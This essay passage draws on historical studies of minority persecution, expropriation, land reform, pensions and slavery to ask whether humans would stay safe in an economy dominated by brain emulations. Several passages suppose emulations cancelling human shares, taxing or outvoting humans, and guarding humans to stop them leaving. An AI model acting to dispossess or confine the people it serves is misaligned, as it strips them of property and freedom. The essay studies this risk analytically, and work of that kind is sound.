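In Jha's model, members of a local majority can trade with newcomers or attack them. If the two groups do the same work, attackers take the victim's property and may also drive away a competitor. If the groups do complementary work, an attack drives away a supplier, and whatever the supplier sold becomes scarcer and more expensive. Lasting peace requires that the groups complement each other, that neither can easily copy or seize what the other supplies, and that both share the gains from trade.

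Humans and emulations would complement each other at first. Emulations would need people to build and repair machines until there were enough good robot bodies, and perhaps to represent them in courts that did not yet recognise them.

The requirement that neither side can copy or seize what the other contributes would fail first. Jha lists land, machines and wealth as things a majority can take by force, and craft skills as things it can learn. Humans would have little else to contribute. A Hindu apprentice needed years to learn a Muslim craftsman's trade, but a firm could scan one skilled volunteer and run a copy on every computer it had.

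Jha's account of Spain is a close parallel to the case of emulations. The Spanish crown had relied on educated Jews as administrators. By the end of the fifteenth century, many Jews had converted to Christianity, some by force, and the converts could do the same work. Jha thinks this helped cause the expulsion of the Jews who had not converted. Emulations would resemble the converts because they would be former humans who had kept all their human skills.

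Jha considers a trading network the safest asset, since nobody can steal a set of relationships and a rival network is of little use until it is large. Humans would have some such relationships. An emulation that wanted to sell to eight billion humans might do better with human partners the customers trusted. But those customers would be worth reaching only while they had money, and emulations that took their money would no longer need to sell them anything.

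The requirement to share the gains would be easier for humans to meet. In the ports, any Muslim could follow the pilgrim routes and become a trader, so Muslims competed with each other and Hindus got good prices. Chinese networks in Indonesia and South Asian ones in East Africa relied on family and community ties, which kept newcomers out and profits high. Jha thinks those profits made the traders tempting targets. Humans who owned much of the emulations' economy would be in a similar position, but they could give away some of their income. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community with a long history in Surat, pay for clinics that also treat people of other religions, and they help non-Bohras after disasters. Humans could likewise pay for hardware that poor emulations could use for free.

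Gifts to rulers are riskier than gifts to the public. Jha suggests that minorities in Kenya and Indonesia who paid politicians for protection gave those politicians a reason to allow occasional attacks, to remind the minorities why they needed protection.

*What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, a Rocking Our Priors podcast page about his research, includes the further condition that the weaker group can credibly threaten to leave or stop producing. A Muslim merchant could sail away with his ship and his contacts. But if a human shareholder moved to the other side of the world, emulations could still cancel the shares on the register.

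### When the majority learns the minority's trade

Germany after the Reformation is a more direct test of what happens when a minority loses its special role. Before 1517, the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend money at interest but tolerated Jewish lenders. Protestants then relaxed the ban in practice, and their emphasis on schooling gave more Christians the education that banking required. *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) found that persecution of Jews and anti-Jewish publications became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones.

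In the working paper behind the article, Becker and Pascali (2018) use a main sample of 1,298 cities that had a Jewish community at some point, with records of killings and expulsions in each century from 1300 to 1900. They compare the change in persecution in cities that became Protestant with the change in cities that stayed Catholic. A city that had always been unusually hostile therefore doesn't distort the result, and neither does a trend that affected all of Germany.

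Most of the increase in persecution among Protestants came from cities where Jews had been moneylenders before the Reformation. Martin Luther's preaching is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Late in life he wrote a pamphlet urging rulers to burn synagogues and expel the Jews, but if Protestants were only following him, persecution should have increased by a similar amount whatever work the local Jews did. The increase was also larger under Calvinist rulers than under Lutheran ones, although Calvin was less hostile to Jews than Luther was and more willing to accept lending at interest.

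This is good but not conclusive evidence for the economic explanation. Luther's pamphlet specifically attacks Jewish lenders, so it may have had more effect on readers who knew such lenders. Becker and Pascali also have no direct measure of how much Protestant and Jewish lenders competed in the decades after 1517. They do show that by 1882 Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant parts of Prussia than in Catholic parts.

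Emulations would take work from human workers as Protestant lenders took it from Jewish ones, but faster and in nearly every trade. A Protestant lender gained customers when his town expelled the Jews, but an emulation that could do a job for a hundredth of a human's wage would gain little from getting rid of human competitors. In a rivalry over jobs, humans would more likely be the angry side. Emulations would have a stronger motive to push humans aside where the two groups wanted the same land and power.

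German rulers who expelled Jews often invited them back a few years later, because doing without them had proved expensive. Emulations that had already replaced human workers would not later find that they needed those workers.

### When a crisis makes a role dangerous

A minority can be in danger even while the majority depends on it. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) studied pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, in the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire where the law confined most Jews. Jews were 11.3% of the Pale's population, but 92% of its grain traders and 37% of its moneylenders. The law kept most of them out of farming, so they did not compete with the peasants who were their customers.

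The researchers divided the region into 576 squares and followed each one from 1800 to 1927. They recorded 638 pogroms, and the average chance of at least one in a given square and year was 0.5%. They then looked at what happened after bad harvests, and whether those harvests coincided with political turmoil, such as a revolution, a lost war or the assassination of the tsar in 1881.

Bad harvests in politically calm years did not make pogroms more likely. Even the famine of 1891, the Russian Empire's largest, did not set off a wave of them. In times of political turmoil, a local crop failure raised the yearly chance of a pogrom by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices raised it by 3.8. When turmoil, crop failure and high prices came together, the chance of a pogrom was about zero in places with no Jewish moneylenders and few Jewish grain traders, but 12.5% where all the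 moneylenders and grain traders were Jews.

Grosfeld and colleagues explain this by how lenders treat borrowers who can't pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a peasant's harvest fails. The lender could collect 60 by taking the family's animals, but he would lose a customer who brings him 20 a year. If the relationship has a 90% chance of continuing each year, he can expect about nine more years, worth 180, so he waits. If political upheaval cuts the chance to 50%, he can expect only one more year, worth 20, so he demands his money. The peasant can't pay and may join a mob instead. As in Copeland's theory about trade between states, people's expectations of the relationship matter more than how much they depend on it now.

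Two other explanations fit the data less well. If peasants had simply blamed Jews for their troubles, they should have attacked them in calm years too, and wherever Jews lived. If they had mainly wanted plunder, Jewish merchants who sold other goods should have been in just as much danger, since they were no poorer than the grain traders, but pogroms were not more common where Jews dominated those other trades. The study's weakness is that occupations were not randomly assigned, and Jews may have become lenders in places that were already more hostile. The researchers looked for signs of this in earlier violence and in the publication of antisemitic books, and found none.

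The state could punish rioters in the first two waves of pogroms, and often did, so weak policing doesn't explain the violence either, at least before 1917. The prospect of punishment was not enough to stop people who thought they were about to lose everything.

In the economy Hanson described in 1994, retired humans would be creditors. Emulations would borrow to pay for the hardware they run on, and one that couldn't repay might have to slow down or stop running. That prospect is at least as frightening as losing farm animals over a debt. For emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, a year-long slump would be over in less than nine hours of human time, so human lenders might sleep through the period when they should have given borrowers more time. They could avoid this by writing automatic extensions into the loans, or by owning shares, which pay less in a bad year without anyone defaulting.

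The German and Russian studies suggest that humans would face one danger when emulations learned to do their work and another whenever emulations owed them money in a crisis. Jha's conditions help with the first danger but not the second. Jews in the Pale supplied something the peasants needed and could not easily replace, and most were too poor for anyone to think they were keeping all the gains, but there was no longer confidence that the relationship would last.

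### Foreign investors

People who live off their property have a different problem, because the property can keep producing without them. Foreign mining and oil companies were often in this position in the twentieth century. The economist Raymond Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain". Before a mine exists, the host country needs the company's money and engineers, so it offers good terms. Once the mine exists, the company can't take it away, and local engineers gradually learn to run it. The country then has less reason to keep its promises.

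In 1971, Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the country's large copper mines, most of which belonged to American companies. President Salvador Allende's government then subtracted what it called excess profits from the compensation, which left the owners of the biggest mines with nothing. The conservatives who voted for nationalisation owned property themselves, and evidently thought the country could take foreigners' mines without endangering their own land. Hanson's shared-law argument would fail if emulations could separate humans' property from their own in the same way. The military government that seized power in 1973 wanted foreign credit, and it agreed to pay the companies.

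Stephen Kobrin counted such seizures in developing countries from 1960 to 1979 in *Expropriation as an Attempt to Control Foreign Firms in LDCs* (1984) and found that they peaked in the mid-1970s. Michael Minor extended the count in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy* (1994) and found that seizures had almost stopped by the early 1990s. Christopher Hajzler's *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* (2012) found a partial revival between 1993 and 2006, mostly in mining and petroleum.

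Fear of losing future investment probably explains part of the decline. Many developing countries were short of money after the debt crisis of the 1980s and could not risk frightening investors. The same fear would protect humans only while emulations wanted more human savings. If the emulations' economy doubled every month and humans owned a shrinking share of it, new human investment would soon be too small to matter.

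Kobrin also argued that governments had learned to control foreign companies through taxes and regulation, so they no longer needed to take them over. Investors kept title to their property while the state took more of the income. A count of expropriations would not include this, or a tax on human shareholders that rose a little every year.

### Landlords and limits on rulers

Landlords have usually been citizens, and often powerful ones, yet many have lost their land. In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), the political scientist Michael Albertus finds that dictatorships have redistributed much more land than democracies have, even though landless voters greatly outnumber landlords. He argues that large redistribution needs rulers who don't depend on landowners, have a reason to weaken them, and face few institutions that could stop them. In a democracy, landowners can often block or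 delay a reform through the courts or an upper house.

Peru's reform shows how quickly owners can lose their land once those obstacles are gone. General Juan Velasco took power in 1968 with officers who had few ties to the great landowning families. His government announced a land reform the next year and took nearly half of the country's farmland within about a decade. It paid much of the compensation in bonds, which inflation later made almost worthless. Ties to landowners seem to have mattered in China too. The Nationalist government did little to redistribute land on the mainland, where many of its supporters owned estates. After it fled to Taiwan in 1949, where it had few ties to the landlords, it carried out a thorough land reform within a few years.

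Humans might begin with both protections, because they would have written the constitution and the first emulations would have human families. Limits on rulers could last longer than family ties, because emulations would want such limits for themselves. But courts protected landlords partly by being slow, and a delay of several years gives little security to people who hope to live off their property for decades.

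Owners may also lose sympathy if they keep an income after giving up the work that once seemed to justify it. Alexis de Tocqueville made this argument about French nobles in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856). Peasants in parts of Germany paid heavier feudal dues than French peasants, but he thought the French hated theirs more because their lords no longer governed the district or kept order in it. English aristocrats still handled much of local government. Tocqueville was interpreting a revolution that had many other causes, including a bankrupt state. If he was right, though, humans would be safer if they kept some public duty that emulations valued, even if emulations could do it themselves.

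### Pensioners and savers

Hanson compares humans to retirees, who are a fairly good example of people who stay safe without working, but their safety does not always come from the law. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant to the US, paid into Social Security for 19 years. The government deported him for having once belonged to the Communist Party, then stopped his pension under a law that covered people deported on such grounds. In 1960, the US Supreme Court upheld the law and ruled that workers do not own their future benefits the way they own property.

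Tens of millions of other Americans kept their pensions, and few had reason to feel less secure, because they knew that nobody could deport them. Votes protect these pensioners more than property law does. Retired people vote in large numbers, and younger voters might have to support their parents if the pensions stopped.

Humans would have less of either protection. If one million emulations each had a vote and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 months. If most emulations were copies of about a thousand people, few would have to support any human who lost their income.

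Detroit's bankruptcy shows how much it matters whether people see someone as a pensioner or an investor. Under the 2014 settlement, most retired city workers had their monthly pensions cut by 4.5% and lost their yearly increases for inflation, while retired police and firefighters lost less. Some bondholders lost more than half of what the city owed them. Private foundations and the state of Michigan put in money to protect the pensions, but nobody did the same for the bonds. Emulations might see humans as pensioners if they remembered working beside them, but would probably see them as bondholders if they had only paid them interest.

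Savers can also lose everything without a hostile law. In Germany in November 1923, one pre-war gold mark was worth a trillion paper marks, so the government's war debt of about 154 billion marks was worth about 15 pre-war pfennigs. Many of the people who lost their savings were elderly members of the middle class. They could vote and had relatives throughout German society, but they recovered only a small part of the money. Humans who held shares, land or hardware would be safer from such inflation than those who held bonds or cash.

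### Groups that declined without being attacked

Most of these cases involve violence or confiscation, because that is what researchers set out to explain. We can't use them to estimate how often groups that lose their economic role come to harm. That would require a list of all such groups, including those whose decline was uneventful.

Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and only a few thousand by the early 1860s, after power looms had taken over their work. Their pay collapsed, and Parliament refused to set a minimum wage for them, but nobody tried to kill them or drive them out. Some of the violence came from the weavers themselves, who smashed power looms in 1826. People who become economically useless may therefore be more likely to be neglected than attacked, especially if they own nothing worth taking. Humans who owned a large part of the economy would be more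 tempting to attack.

The weavers' children could work in the factories, and Muslims in the Indian ports could take up gem cutting after they lost their shipping. Groups of people have roughly equal abilities, so those who lose one kind of work can usually learn another. Humans could not keep switching jobs for long if emulations learned each new job faster and then made copies of whichever one did it best.

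These changes were also slow. The handloom weavers' decline took about forty years, and Becker and Pascali measure persecution by the century. People had time to move, retrain or find political allies. If Hanson's forecast is right, humans might have only a few months to do the same.

### Slavery

Slavery is the clearest case of a powerful group that depended heavily on a weaker one and still oppressed it. In 1860, the United States had nearly four million enslaved people. Most Southern plantations depended on them to grow cotton, which made up more than half of the country's exports. Owners and slaves often lived on the same land and knew each other for life. Neither the contact nor the dependence led owners to free their slaves, and the states that depended most on slavery went to war to keep it.

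Slave owners obtained people's work by force. The attack-or-trade inequality in its simplest form leaves out this option because it assumes that an attack destroys the gains from human work. Force works less well for tasks that need judgement or willing effort, and it requires guards. Emulations would find guarding easy, because a supervisor running at 1,000 times human speed could watch a thousand people as closely as a human overseer watches one. If emulations became powerful while they still needed human labour, they would have a reason to keep humans alive, but also a reason to stop them from leaving.

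Even whether owners protect their workers' lives depends on how much it costs to replace them. On the sugar islands of the Caribbean, deaths among enslaved people generally exceeded births, and for a long time planters bought replacements from Africa. As Britain became likely to end the slave trade, some planters began to encourage births and improve conditions. A human-owned emulation would be in a worse position than the enslaved people on those islands, because its owner could replace it with a saved copy at almost no cost.

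Scarce workers sometimes gain freedom instead. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, serfdom declined in much of western Europe but became harsher in the east. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity alone can't explain such outcomes. Scarcity lets workers demand more, but it also gives landowners more to gain by tying them down, and politics decides which side wins. Workers are better off if they can run away to another employer who will protect them, which is close to Jha's point about being able to leave. This suggests that humans would be safer with several independent emulation cities competing for their work than with one that employed them all.

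When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million, about 40% of annual government spending, to compensate the owners. The people they had enslaved got none of it. The owners had seats in Parliament and relatives and creditors throughout the British upper class, and many other rich people disliked cancelling any kind of property without payment. The law protected the owners because they belonged to the class that made it, even though the plantations depended on the workers and could have run without most of the owners, many of whom lived in Britain.
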